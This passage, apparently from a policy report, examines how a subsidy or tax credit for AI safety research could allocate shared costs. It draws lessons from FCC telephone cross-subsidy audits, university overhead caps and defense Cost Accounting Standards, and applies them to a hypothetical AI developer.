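Illinois Bell also paid AT&T a percentage of its revenue for telephones, patents and advice. In 1923 the Chicago share was about $1,724,000, though the company estimated it could have supplied its own telephones for $709,000. The Court wanted to know what the remaining services had cost AT&T.

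The FCC's 1986 rules were meant to stop the regulated side of a telephone company from overpaying its affiliates or undercharging them. The company had to record asset transfers in the regulated accounts at cost or market value, whichever was better for telephone customers. This meant using the lower figure for purchases from an affiliate and the higher one for sales to one.

Invoices don't capture every transfer. When California's utility regulator audited the regional company Pacific Telesis, it found that the regulated telephone business had trained employees who then moved to unregulated affiliates, or went on loan to them, without adequate payment. The affiliates had also received free services and property at below market value, and had benefited from the telephone company's reputation. The auditors proposed that the affiliates pay a royalty for these advantages.

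### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed 11 FCC audits from 1984 to 1986 and saw no evidence of major misallocation. But when the FCC reviewed the rates for 1989 and 1990, it compared the companies with one another and disallowed about $214 million of costs they had charged to basic telephone service. The FCC concluded that these costs belonged to installing and maintaining wiring inside customers' buildings, which was unregulated.

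GAO's *FCC's Oversight Efforts to Control Cross-Subsidization* (1993) reported that visits to company offices had uncovered more than $300 million of misallocated costs. Both the outside accountants and the FCC staff who reviewed their work had missed them. For comparison, the companies' unregulated services then earned about $3.5 billion a year, though the $300 million may have built up over several years.

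It is hard to tell whether the companies shifted more costs once separation ended or the FCC had become better at detecting it. The FCC's 14 auditors could examine each area of each company's accounts only about once every 18 years, and the law barred penalties for anything more than five years old. The outside audits were more frequent but often weak. FCC staff reviewed 17 of them from 1990 and found problems with the detailed testing in 15 and with the review of affiliates' dealings in 13.

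In 1990 the appeals court set aside the FCC's decision to stop requiring separate subsidiaries, but the FCC kept its allocation rules. The FCC had argued that changes in the market made cross-subsidy less likely, but it couldn't identify any such changes since it had last insisted on separation, 14 months before it began the third inquiry. The court added that the FCC could have argued that more efficient services were worth some loss of protection. The FCC let the companies continue existing services without separate subsidiaries while it reconsidered, and proposed stronger accounting rules in place of separation.

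Price caps then made the rules less important. The FCC applied caps to AT&T in 1989 and to the regional companies in 1991. In 2001 it froze parts of the division between state and interstate costs, and in 2006 it was still asking for comments on how to reform the process (*Jurisdictional Separations and Referral to the Federal-State Joint Board*). In 2008 the FCC released AT&T from most of the cost allocation rules because the company's recorded costs no longer determined its interstate prices.

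### Who pays for a data center's power lines

Electricity regulators now face a related dispute over data centers. A large data center may need new power lines and substations years before it uses all the electricity its developer requested. If the project shrinks or moves elsewhere, other customers may have to pay for the capacity.

The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because it lacked the transmission capacity. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved special terms for new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. These data centers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a period to build up their use. They must also show that they can afford this and pay a fee if they cancel. Large technology companies had opposed the terms, arguing that they singled out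 data centers.

As a simplified example, suppose new transmission costs $100 million a year. A data center contracts for 900 megawatts but at first draws a steady 300. Other customers draw 450 megawatts on average and 900 in the busiest hour. The utility has to build for that hour.

| Basis for dividing the $100m | Data center's share | Data center's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used over the year | 300 of 750 MW | $40m |
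| Demand in the busiest hour | 300 of 1,200 MW | $25m |
| The same, if the data center cuts its use to 100 MW in that hour | 100 of 1,000 MW | $10m |
| Contracted capacity | 900 of 1,800 MW | $50m |
| 85% of the data center's contracted capacity | 765 of 1,665 MW | $46m |

Dividing costs by demand in the busiest hour rewards the data center for cutting its use when the grid is strained, which may save the utility from building more. But once the utility has built the lines, cutting use in that hour only moves $15 million of their cost to other customers. Dividing costs by contracted capacity makes the data center pay for what it asked the utility to build.

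After the decision, AEP Ohio reported that requests from data centers had fallen from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Some of the withdrawn projects may have moved to other states, but a fall that large suggests many developers had asked for more than they expected to need.

An AI developer could charge its product teams on the same principle. The hypothetical developer uses 48 million chip-hours a year to serve customers, but suppose it reserves 80 million so that it can answer quickly at busy times. If it charges the product teams for all 80 million, it spreads the cost of the cluster over 352 million chip-hours, and the price per chip-hour falls from $3.125 to $2.84. The safety team's bill falls from $100 million to $91 million. The developer should still charge the safety team only for the hours it uses, so that the credit doesn't reward reserving chips and leaving them idle.

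### A separate safety unit

A legislature could avoid much of this allocation by subsidizing only safety units that have their own staff, accounts and cluster. The hypothetical developer's safety work takes the equivalent of 100 full-time staff and 32 million chip-hours on a shared cluster that is busy 80% of the time. A single group's demand is less even, so suppose a separate cluster would be busy only 60% of the time. The unit would then need about 53 million available chip-hours, at $2.50 each. Suppose also that its own security and administration would cost $30 million.

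| | Shared, with allocation | Separate unit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $100m | $133m |
| Staff | $60m | $60m |
| Security, software and administration | $20m | $30m |
| Total before any base model | $180m | $223m |
| Credit at 25% | $45m | $56m |

Separation would add $43 million a year to the cost of the same research. Excluding the base model, the developer's narrow and broad claims differ by $64 million, which is worth $16 million in credit. The extra cost is therefore more than twice the credit at stake in the dispute that separation was meant to settle. It would disappear if the separate unit could keep its cluster as busy as the shared one and run its services as cheaply, so the comparison depends on how uneven the safety team's demand is.

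The parent would also have spare capacity on its old cluster until it found another use for the machines or a contract expired. Racster feared the same problem for the local telephone companies. The safety unit would have only about 6,000 accelerators, compared with about 45,000 in the shared cluster, so it could not run an experiment that needed 10,000 at once.

**Access to models.** The unit couldn't afford to train a $375 million model. For experiments that only query a released model, it could pay the customer price, much as AT&T's subsidiary paid the published price for transmission. But interpretability researchers need the weights, and they often want to study a model before its release or at several stages of training, and there is no public price for that kind of access.

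A subsidy could come with the condition that the parent give the unit each model at the same time and on the same terms as its capabilities researchers. This condition would follow the third Computer Inquiry, which required telephone companies to let competitors connect to the network on terms comparable to their own. The parent could charge the unit the cost of copying the model, plus the cost of any training added at the unit's request.

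The developer would have to replace its 100 researchers who work part-time on safety with 40 who work on it full-time. The payroll would stay at $60 million, but the safety unit would lose people who spend the rest of their week training models and know how models fail. A ban on shared staff would also have made it harder for Anthropic to temporarily reassign product engineers in 2026. If the rules let people move between the safety unit and the rest of the company, the developer would need to record their time again.

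A telephone company wanted its regulated side to pay affiliates too much and charge them too little. A developer with a safety subsidy would want its safety unit to do the same with the rest of the company. It might sell the unit old chips above market value, or have the unit pay researchers who spend their time improving products.

A remedy could follow the FCC's rule for transferred assets. If an hour on the parent's cluster costs $3.125 and a cloud provider charges $4, the unit should record an hour bought from the parent at $3.125 and an hour sold to the parent at $4. The unit's cluster has about 21 million idle hours a year. If capabilities researchers used 10 million of them without paying, the unit's claim would include $25 million of computing for capabilities work. Under this rule, the parent would pay $40 million for those hours, and the unit would subtract that from its claim.

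Auditors can easily check a separate payroll and cluster contract, and nobody would need to estimate safety's share of the parent's idle time. But models, staff and research findings would still pass between the safety subsidiary and its parent, and the accountants who audited the telephone companies often tested such dealings poorly.

The telephone cases suggest separating work that shares little with the rest of the company, such as theoretical research or experiments on models that anyone can download. Separation would do more harm to research that depends on unreleased models and the people who train them, so a credit should allow developers to keep that research in the shared organization and allocate its costs. The credit should not pay more for the same research because a company has separated it, since the hypothetical developer would then collect another $11 million for running its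 safety work less efficiently.

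## Caps, flat rates and thresholds in place of exact allocation

Moving safety work into a separate unit would cost the hypothetical developer $43 million a year. If the work stays in the shared organization, auditors have to check prices, timesheets and overhead pools. A payer can avoid much of that checking with a cruder rule, such as paying direct costs plus 25%. The rule will misstate almost every claimant's costs, but it leaves claimants fewer choices to exploit. The narrow and broad claims for the same research differ by $124 million, so a rule that missed the true cost by $20 million could still be an improvement.

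In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed federal grant rules that would abolish fixed-amount subawards, in which a grantee passes on a set sum for a piece of work, because OMB considers them too hard to oversee (OMB, 2026). The rules would also discourage grantees from using contracts that reimburse a contractor's costs, because such contracts weaken the incentive to control spending and need close oversight.

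### Direct costs only

The US research credit mostly follows this rule. It covers wages, supplies, some computer rental and usually 65% of payments to outside researchers, but not general overhead. Examiners can check these costs against payslips and invoices, and a company can't increase its credit by assigning general overhead to research.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a direct cost. If the hypothetical developer could claim only pay, it would claim $60 million, a third of the $180 million that detailed allocation gives before including any base model costs. If metered chip-hours also counted, at $3.125 each, the claim would be $160 million. If rented chips counted but owned chips did not, the developer could raise its claim from $60 million to $188 million by renting chips at $4 a chip-hour.

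Excluding overhead also encourages duplication. The developer gets no credit for the security department that protects every team, but it would get credit for a security engineer who worked only for the safety team. It might hire one even if the shared department could do the job for less.

A funder that supplies computing time directly doesn't have to decide what an hour on the grantee's cluster costs or who pays for idle machines. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with grants of up to £1 million and separate access to cloud computing from Amazon Web Services. This arrangement suits outside researchers who work with models they can run in a public cloud, but it is less useful to a developer that wants to keep an unreleased model on its own machines.

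Universities need more than funding for direct costs, because every grant also requires a building, electricity and accountants. According to The Scientist's *Indirect Cost Caps*, the US government first paid for these with a fixed sum, then with a fixed percentage, and finally at a rate negotiated with each institution.

### Direct costs plus a flat percentage

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program for 2021 to 2027, pays overhead at 25% of a project's eligible direct costs, excluding subcontracts and money that the grantee passes on to others. The EU adopted the single rate in 2014 to simplify the rules of an earlier program, which let participants claim their actual overhead or use one of several flat rates.

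The program makes an exception for services that an institution supplies to itself. A university can charge a project for time on its own computing facility at a unit cost based on its usual accounts. That unit cost can include the facility's actual overhead, but the university can't then add the 25% flat rate. The same exception would matter to an AI developer, because the price of a chip-hour already includes the building and the electricity. With the exception, the hypothetical developer would claim $175 million, made up of $60 million of pay, $15 million of overhead on that pay and $100 million of computing. Without it, the flat rate would add another $25 million for costs that the chip-hour price mostly covers.

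American grantees without a negotiated overhead rate can use a default rate, which the government raised from 10% to 15% of "modified total direct costs", according to Northern Arizona University's *Specific updates to Uniform Guidance*. That base excludes equipment, rent and most of the value of large subawards. A grantee can therefore charge $150,000 of overhead on $1 million of salaries but none on $1 million of servers. The exclusion stops grantees from collecting overhead for signing one large purchase order, even though servers also create overhead, such as power and cooling.

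A flat rate also limits the incentive to relabel labor. If the developer spread its $200 million of shared services by labor, each relabeled dollar of pay would bring in 33 cents of credit, only slightly more than the 31 cents at a flat 25%. But if the developer automated away half its payroll and kept the same services, the credit would rise to 42 cents under the labor-based method and stay at 31 cents under the flat rate.

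The weak point of a flat rate is the border between direct costs and overhead. If the developer booked $10 million of its shared security staff directly to safety projects, its claim would rise by $12.5 million. The flat rate would add $2.5 million to the $10 million, even though those staff were no longer in the overhead pool that the rate covers.

### Stanford and the 1991 cap on administration

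In 1990 Paul Biddle, a Navy official who oversaw research contracts at Stanford University, alleged that the university had overcharged the government by as much as $200 million over the previous decade. Stanford was then charging more than 70 cents of overhead for each dollar in its base. At a congressional hearing in March 1991, investigators described overhead accounts that included flowers and antiques for the president's house and depreciation on a yacht. Stanford withdrew some of the charges, the government cut its rate to 55.5%, and the university's president, Donald Kennedy, announced his resignation that summer.

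Much more money depended on written agreements than on the yacht that made the headlines. In those agreements, Navy officials had accepted allocation methods that Biddle thought too generous. Stanford settled the dispute in 1994 for about $1.2 million, and the Navy said it had found no fraud. As with the General Dynamics gun, the government had trouble recovering money because its own staff had approved the practices in dispute.

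Since October 1991, OMB has capped the administrative costs that all universities can recover at 26% of the base, with no similar limit on buildings and equipment. Administration is hard to trace to a project and easy to pad, so it made sense to cap it first.

A cap on one part of overhead gives a university a reason to move costs into another. With administrative recovery capped at 26%, a university with administrative costs of 32% and facilities costs of 25% can recover 51% instead of 57%. If it reclassifies three points of administration as building operations, it recovers 54%. The cap has also stayed the same while federal rules on research security and conduct have grown, so universities bear part of the cost of complying with them.

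Another reform of the 1990s was meant to make cost figures more consistent instead of limiting them. From 1996, universities had to follow versions of the Cost Accounting Standards, which required them to separate direct from indirect costs in the same way each time. Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* (2026) reports research by Anthony Le and colleagues, who found that the cost of research then fell with no observable change in the number of publications or patents. They think costs fell mainly because clearer accounts helped the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, choose more efficient applicants.

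This is a good argument against assuming that only a cap can lower costs, although publications and patents are rough measures of research. It applies less well to a tax credit, because a grant agency can turn down an expensive applicant but a tax authority has to pay everyone who qualifies.

### The 15% limit at the National Institutes of Health

On February 7, 2025, NIH announced that it would pay no more than 15% for overhead on new and existing grants, starting the next working day. Many large universities had negotiated rates above 50%. *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives the example of a $1 million grant that would normally come with about $600,000 for overhead and would now come with $150,000. NIH expected to save $4 billion and spend it on direct research costs.

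The first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap on NIH overhead payments in 2017, partly to bring them closer to the rates that private foundations pay. Universities reply that the comparison is misleading, because foundations often cover items as direct costs that federal rules classify as overhead. They also say overhead payments fund things researchers need, such as computing clusters and hazardous waste disposal. An institution that lost the money would have to find it elsewhere or do less research.

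Congress rejected the 2017 proposal and barred NIH from using its funds to impose such a cap, according to Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants*. A district court blocked the 15% limit in March 2025 and made its order permanent in April. The First Circuit appeals court unanimously upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, finding that NIH had violated that provision and its department's regulations. The government did not petition the Supreme Court before the deadline. Courts have also blocked similar limits at the Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*.

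The judges ruled on what NIH could do under existing law, so the case is not evidence that 15% is too low. Congress can set a low rate. It already limits overhead to 30% on the Department of Agriculture's research and education programs, according to the Congressional Research Service.

University and research associations have proposed a replacement, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. It would charge more of today's overhead to the individual projects that need it, with no uniform cap. The 2026 funding laws kept the negotiated rates, but Congress wrote in explanatory statements that FAIR deserved further consideration. Senator Capito has endorsed the model, according to Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). OMB worries that it would increase payments to large organizations and leave the system just as complex.

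Such a reform is hard to judge by its headline rate. One of the 2026 laws, the defense authorization act, forbids the Defense Secretary to change universities' rates until the department has developed a model that lowers the rate for every institution (quoted in APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language*, 2026). A model could meet that condition without saving any money by moving laboratory space from overhead to direct costs.

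OMB's May 2026 proposal would keep the negotiated rates but have agencies prefer institutions with lower ones, all else being equal. According to *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026), political appointees would make those decisions. The proposal would also disallow some costs that grants now cover, including journal subscriptions and publication costs without prior approval. Publication costs would matter for a safety subsidy that required developers to publish their findings.

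Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains that a law signed in September 2026 prevents OMB from finalizing the proposal through December 11. Congress had not settled funding for 2027 by early December. The Senate committee's bills would keep the rates negotiated for 2024, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and House bills would do the same for several science agencies. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB was preparing for temporary funding until March 31.

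### Who loses under a flat rate

A flat rate underpays organizations with high overhead and overpays those with low overhead. Suppose a small interpretability laboratory spends $3 million a year on researchers and $1 million on rented chips. Its secure office, data protection, accountants and lawyers cost another $2.4 million, so its overhead is 60% of its direct costs. The hypothetical developer's safety work has $160 million of direct costs, if metered chip-hours count as direct, and a $20 million share of services, so its overhead is 12.5%.

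| | Small laboratory | Hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $4.0m | $160m |
| Actual overhead | $2.4m | $20m |
| Actual total | $6.4m | $180m |
| Total at a flat 15% | $4.6m | $184m |
| Total at a flat 25% | $5.0m | $200m |
| Gain or loss in a 25% credit, at a flat 25% | −$0.35m | +$5m |

The developer gains because its spending on chips enlarges the base for the flat rate without requiring proportionally more lawyers and accountants. Applying the rate only to staff pay would remove the gain, but it would also cut the laboratory's overhead allowance from $1 million to $750,000.

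The shortfall is more serious when a grant is meant to pay the whole cost. At a flat 25%, the laboratory would have to raise $1.4 million a year from other sources to do research that the funder had agreed to support. A university might cover this from tuition or its endowment, but a young nonprofit may have neither.

Letting every claimant choose between the flat rate and its documented costs would solve the laboratory's problem, but the payer would overpay on average because each organization would use whichever method gave it more. The laboratory would document its $6.4 million, while the developer would take the flat rate and claim $200 million. The payer could offer the choice only to organizations below a certain size. That would also spare small groups with low overhead the expense of documenting it, which is the main attraction of the American default rate.

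### A fixed share for items with two uses

Software written for a company's own administration, such as a payroll system, has to pass an extra test of innovation to qualify for the US research credit. The test doesn't apply to software that lets customers or suppliers deal with the company. Many systems serve both purposes, and Treasury regulations from 2016 presume that these are for internal use.

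The company can first separate any part that serves only outsiders, which is exempt from the extra test. If the remainder serves both groups, a safe harbor lets the company count 25% of the remainder's research cost without passing that test. The research must meet the credit's ordinary conditions, and the company must reasonably expect outsiders to account for at least 10% of the remainder's use.

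Suppose a billing system costs $8 million in qualifying research expenses, including $2 million for a customer website and $6 million for a database that customers and staff share. The company can count the $2 million plus a quarter of the $6 million, or $3.5 million, whether it forecasts that customers will account for 10% or 60% of the database's use. If it forecasts 9%, it can count only the $2 million, unless the database passes the innovation test. The company doesn't have to trace each line of code to a user, but raising the forecast from 9% to 10% can add $1.5 million to its claim.

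A safety credit could copy the rule by substituting safety use for outside use. The hypothetical developer would claim its dedicated staff and safety chip-hours in full, for $136 million, and then a quarter of everything shared:

- $15 million for the 100 mixed staff, less than the $24 million their recorded time supports
- $50 million for shared services, where safety's 10% share just meets the minimum
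- $94 million for the base model, since safety accounts for 16% of its later use

The total is $295 million, $55 million more than the broad claim. The Treasury can tolerate a large error for a billing database because the sums are modest. Here, the charge for the base model alone is more than twice the $45 million that a model for safety research would cost by itself, and more than nine times safety's $10 million incremental cost.

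The developer could go further by adding a small safety component to large capabilities projects. If it expected safety teams to account for 10% of the use of capabilities research that cost $125 million, it could claim $31 million of that cost and collect almost $8 million. A fixed share would be safer for small items such as shared software tools, set close to the percentage that safety teams typically use. The law should explicitly exclude base models from the fixed share by name.

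### A threshold for minor commercial use

European state-aid law restricts public money that gives a business an advantage over its competitors. A university that rents out time on a publicly funded microscope is doing business under this law, so officials might have to split the microscope's cost between teaching, public research and paying customers.

The European Commission's framework for research aid lets publicly funded research facilities avoid dividing costs between public and commercial work when commercial use is minor. The commercial work must be necessary for running the facility or closely tied to its main purpose. It must also use the same inputs as the public work, such as equipment and staff, and take up no more than 20% of the facility's capacity each year. The public funding can then fall entirely outside the state-aid rules. The EU's 2021 regulation on its shared supercomputers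 also limited commercial services to 20% of the EU's share of access time.

Like the 80% rule for researchers' wages, the threshold treats a mostly qualifying item as wholly qualifying. A public laboratory doesn't have to account for small jobs and can sell time that would otherwise go unused. The drawback is the abrupt change in treatment at 20%. For some infrastructure that receives aid under the rules, the EU reduces this problem by requiring governments to monitor commercial use and recover money if that use exceeds the original plan.

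The rule would give the hypothetical developer nothing for its shared cluster, because safety takes only 8% of the capacity and other work takes most of the rest. It would suit a separate safety cluster with about 53 million available chip-hours, of which safety research would use 32 million. The parent company could use up to 10.7 million more for products without reducing the unit's $223 million claim. The cluster would be busy 80% of the time instead of 60%, which would remove one of the main objections to a separate cluster. But at $2.50 a chip-hour, the credit would pay $6.7 million toward product work.

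As with OpenAI's compute pledge, the law would need to define capacity carefully. The parent's 10.7 million hours would be 20% of the available hours but 25% of the hours used. If the law counted available hours, the developer could raise its allowance by buying machines and leaving them idle, so used hours would be the better measure.

### The four rules applied to one developer

All the claims below use the same safety research. Only the fixed-share rule includes any of the base model.

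| Rule | Claim | Credit at 25% | Easiest way to inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed allocation, for comparison | $180m | $45m | Choose a favorable allocation base |
| Direct costs only, without owned chips | $60m | $15m | Rent chips, if rent qualifies |
| Direct costs only, with metered chip-hours | $160m | $40m | Book shared staff to safety projects |
| Direct costs plus 25% of pay | $175m | $44m | Relabel pay, at $1.25 of claim per dollar |
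| Direct costs plus 25% of pay and computing | $200m | $50m | Run or relabel jobs, at $3.91 per chip-hour |
| A quarter of each item with two uses | $295m | $74m | Give large shared projects a 10% safety use |
| 20% threshold, with a separate cluster | $223m | $56m | Fill the allowance with product work |

For this developer, adding 25% to pay and charging chip-hours at their metered price comes within $5 million of detailed allocation. This is partly luck, because actual services happen to be 33% of safety pay, and the same percentage can be far off, as it is for the small laboratory. Even when the percentage is wrong, the rule has an advantage over the others in the table because it replaces allocation only for the $20 million of services that are hardest to measure, and keeps meters and time records for the $160 million that the developer can measure.

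## Keeping the method fixed from year to year and checking it

Suppose the invented developer submits the narrow claim one year and the broad claim the next, while its safety research stays the same. Its recorded safety spending rises from $116 million to $240 million. The credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requires spending to grow, so the developer would get nothing for the second year if it used the narrow method in both years, but it gets $60 million by switching.

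It could also do this repeatedly. In the third year it returns to the narrow method and records a fall in spending. It gets no credit that year, but it would have earned none for unchanged work anyway. In the fourth year it switches again and collects another $60 million.

To prevent this, the tax authority can make the developer recalculate the earlier year using the new method. Both years then come to $240 million, so spending has not risen and the credit is zero.

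### Comparing two years on equal terms

The US research credit also rewards spending above an earlier level. Section 41 of the tax code requires a company to calculate its earlier research expenses consistently with those in the year of the claim, even if the deadline for correcting the old tax returns has passed. The company also adjusts the earlier years' figures if it buys or sells a business. A similar adjustment in a safety credit would prevent a developer from passing the growth test just by acquiring a safety laboratory.

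Under the alternative formula, the research credit is 14% of the year's research expenses above half their average over the previous three years. The table applies that formula to the developer's safety spending, assuming its work has not changed for four years.

| Previous three years | This year | Spending above half the average | Credit at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow method | Narrow method | $58m | $8.1m |
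| Narrow method | Broad method | $182m | $25.5m |
| Recalculated by the broad method | Broad method | $120m | $16.8m |

Recalculation removes half of what the developer would gain by switching to the broad method. The other half comes from the method itself, and the developer would get it every year if it had used that method from the start. The proposed safety credit has the same problem in any year when research actually grows. If the developer hires one more safety researcher, it passes the growth test under either method, and its credit is about $29 million or about $60 million, depending on the method.

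Recalculation also depends on old records. A developer that left its part-time safety staff out of last year's claim may have no record of how they spent their time. If it wants to start sampling their time, it should do so for a full year while still claiming by the old method, so that it has two comparable years when it switches.

Recorded spending can rise even when neither the work nor the method changes. For example, each used chip-hour costs more when other teams use the cluster less. The growth test could avoid this by valuing both years' chip-hours and staff time at the same prices. A developer that did more research on cheaper chips would then rightly pass.

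But keeping the method fixed doesn't correct for work that the method leaves out. Suppose the developer increases its dedicated safety staff from 60 to 70, while the 100 people who divide their time cut their safety work from 40% of the week to 25%. The narrow claim rises from $116 million to $122 million, and the developer earns a credit of $30.5 million. But its total safety effort has fallen from the equivalent of 100 full-time people to 95.

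### How defense contractors commit to a method

Under CAS 401, a large defense contractor must record its costs using the same practices it used to estimate them in its proposal, so that the government can compare the two. *Part 9904* lists three practices that have to match: which costs the contractor treats as direct, which pool each indirect cost goes into, and how it allocates indirect costs to the contract.

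Percentages added to estimates are a common difficulty. A manufacturer might estimate the metal that a contract needs and add, say, 8% for scrap. If it later records all the metal in one account, nobody can check whether the scrap came to 8%. An official interpretation of CAS 401 treats this as inconsistent if the percentage accounts for a significant part of the cost and the contractor has no data to support it. An AI developer that added 10% to every safety budget for crashed runs should likewise have to record crashed runs separately. For a safety credit, the project plan filed before the work began could serve as the estimate.

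CAS 402, the rule against double charging, requires a contractor to treat like costs as either always direct or always indirect. For example, a factory has ten firefighters for general protection and spreads their cost over all its contracts. A new contract involves highly flammable materials and needs three more firefighters at a fixed post. The contractor may charge the new contract directly for those three and also for a share of the other ten only if its disclosed practices treat the two groups as serving different purposes.

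The invented developer could break this rule with its security staff. Suppose security accounts for $40 million of its shared services, so safety's 10% share is $4 million. The developer then starts charging safety directly for the engineers who guard the safety team's test environments, who cost $5 million, but leaves in the pool the $15 million cost of engineers who guard the other teams' test environments. Safety now pays $5 million plus a tenth of the remaining $35 million, or $8.5 million. If the developer also charged the other teams directly for their engineers, the pool would shrink to $20 million and safety would pay $7 million. The extra $1.5 million is a double charge, because safety pays the full cost of guarding its own test environments and a tenth of the cost of guarding everyone else's.

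A large contractor sets out its practices in a Disclosure Statement. If it sometimes treats a type of cost as direct and sometimes as indirect, it must give the criteria for each treatment. Under CAS 402, those criteria determine whether two costs serve the same purpose, so whoever drafts them has considerable power. A developer could write that guarding safety experiments is a different purpose from guarding product experiments, and the double charge would then comply. Telephone companies' allocation manuals had a similar weakness, because the outside auditors took the manual's adequacy for granted. A tax official would need to read a developer's statement before the first claim and reject distinctions that have no basis in the work.

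### Changing the method

A contractor can change its practices if circumstances change. In another illustration in *Part 9904*, a company allocates planning costs among its contracts in proportion to direct labor, then bids for a contract that needs a disproportionate amount of planning. It may allocate these costs by the number of planning documents instead, as long as it does so for every contract and amends its Disclosure Statement.

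Such a change can alter what the government pays on contracts it has already signed. Suppose a contractor has $10 million of overhead and charges half of it to contracts that reimburse its costs. If a new allocation base raises that share to 70%, the government pays $2 million more for the same work. If the contractor chose the change, the government can adjust contract prices so that its total bill doesn't rise. Officials may accept a higher bill if they find the change desirable and not detrimental to the government. If a new standard forces the change, the contractor may be able to recover the increase, according to *CAS Board Formally Rescinds Four Standards*, an advisory note from the accounting firm BDO.

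The 2026 defense authorization act excludes fixed-price contracts from these adjustments and requires officials to consider all of a contractor's changes in one fiscal year together, according to Redstone GCI's *do cost accounting standards cas apply to fixed price contracts and subcontracts*. A saving from one change could therefore offset an increase from another.

A safety credit could use a simpler version. Until the tax authority approved a change of method, the credit would pay on the lower of the figures that the old and new methods gave for the current year. A developer that moved from the narrow method to the broad one would collect about $29 million in a year of real growth, and would have to justify the other $31 million before receiving it. Officials should readily approve changes that replace a guess with a measurement, because otherwise a developer would have to keep repeating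 the mistakes in its first claim.

### The changes of 2026

In 2026 Congress and the Cost Accounting Standards Board sharply reduced the number of contractors that must follow this procedure. The new figures are in the Board's final rule, *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026), which took effect on October 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
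| General threshold for a contract to come under the standards | $2.5m, once the contractor had one contract above $7.5m | $35m |
| Full coverage | $50m | $100m |
| Disclosure Statement | $50m | $100m |

Contracts between $35 million and $100 million generally come under only four standards, CAS 401, 402, 405 and 406, according to CohnReznick's *Major Cost Accounting Standards changes*. CAS 405 covers costs that the government refuses to pay, and CAS 406 covers the choice of accounting period. CAS 418, on dividing cost pools, and CAS 420, on independent research, do not apply at this level, although the general procurement regulations have their own rules on such costs. A contract in this range can still come under full coverage if the same business unit's covered awards reached $100 million in its previous accounting period.

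A business unit that was under full coverage only because of the old threshold can move its contracts to the four standards at the start of its next accounting year if it has no unresolved violations.

The Cost Accounting Standards Board estimated that 773 entities, with contracts worth $1.22 trillion, came under full coverage in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Raising the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million would have reduced this to 564 entities with contracts worth $1.21 trillion, removing about 27% of the entities but less than 1% of the dollars. Much of this increase only makes up for inflation, which alone would have raised the 2000 threshold to $92 million, according to the Board's March proposal. The general threshold rose fourteenfold, and the Board expected that change to remove about 60% of covered business segments while keeping more than 90% of the dollars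 covered.

The Board also withdrew several standards on measuring costs because it considered commercial accounting rules close enough. In August it removed CAS 408 on paid leave, CAS 411 on the cost of materials, and most of CAS 404 and 409 on buying and depreciating equipment. According to *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP* (Smith, 2026), this eliminated 68 of the 72 requirements in those four standards. In October the Board removed CAS 407, on the use of standard costs for labor and materials. It kept the standards on consistency and on allocating shared costs.

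Changes in depreciation can have a large effect on an AI developer's reported spending. Suppose the invented developer bought $2.4 billion of chips and spread the cost over six years, at $400 million a year. After one year, it decides the chips will last four years in total. Under commercial accounting rules, it spreads the remaining $2 billion over three years, at about $667 million a year, and doesn't restate the year before. The tenth of depreciation assigned to safety rises by about $27 million. The new estimate could be an honest response to faster new chips, but the increase would pass the growth test without any new research. A safety credit that relied on commercial accounts would need its own rule for recalculating the earlier year.

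The Pentagon wants to go further, and a September 14, 2026 memo from Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave it 60 days to send the Board proposals that would make exemption from the standards the default. According to the National Law Review's *DoW Signals Major Shift Away from CAS*, the standards would then apply mainly to development work that the Pentagon awards without competition and pays for based on cost. The proposals would not be binding until the Board acted on them. David Berteau, a former Pentagon official, predicted "a long journey" from the memo to contracts in Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026). In December, GAO reported in *Cost Accounting Standards* that the October thresholds would probably reduce the number of covered contractors, and that two Pentagon agencies had identified guidance they still needed to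 update.

The Pentagon still wants actual cost information. In August it told its negotiators to seek it for purchases of $10 million or more, including from suppliers, according to Mondaq's *CAS Board Raises Contract Thresholds To $35 Million And Eliminates CAS 407*. In October it confirmed that price adjustments under the standards remained in place, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards* reported.

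### Compliance cost against protection

The main argument for these changes is that special accounting rules keep newcomers out of government work, which is plausible because a commercial company may need new systems and staff to comply. The Board asked for estimates of the savings, but none of the nine sets of comments it received included figures. There is much better evidence on how many dollars stay covered than on what coverage costs.

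Suppose a full statement, with supporting records and an outside audit, costs the invented developer $2 million a year. Its broad and narrow claims differ by $31 million a year in credit, so the statement would save the public more than it costs even if it prevented only a small part of that difference. But the small interpretability laboratory has total costs of $6.4 million, so a 25% credit is worth $1.6 million, and even a $200,000 statement would use up an eighth of the credit.

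A size threshold therefore makes sense for a safety credit too. Small claimants could skip the statement and instead be held to the method they used in their first claim. Similarly, under CAS 402, if a contractor hasn't filed a Disclosure Statement, officials go by the practices it used in its proposal.

The threshold should reduce paperwork without removing the rules on allocation. A developer could satisfy CAS 401 and 402 while charging $60 million of the base model's cost to safety, provided it used the broad method every year and applied it evenly to all its projects.

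The Board's final rule applies the Disclosure Statement threshold to each business unit separately. A safety credit should count related companies together, as the research credit does, because a developer could otherwise split its safety work among subsidiaries that each fall below the threshold.

### A short statement for an AI developer

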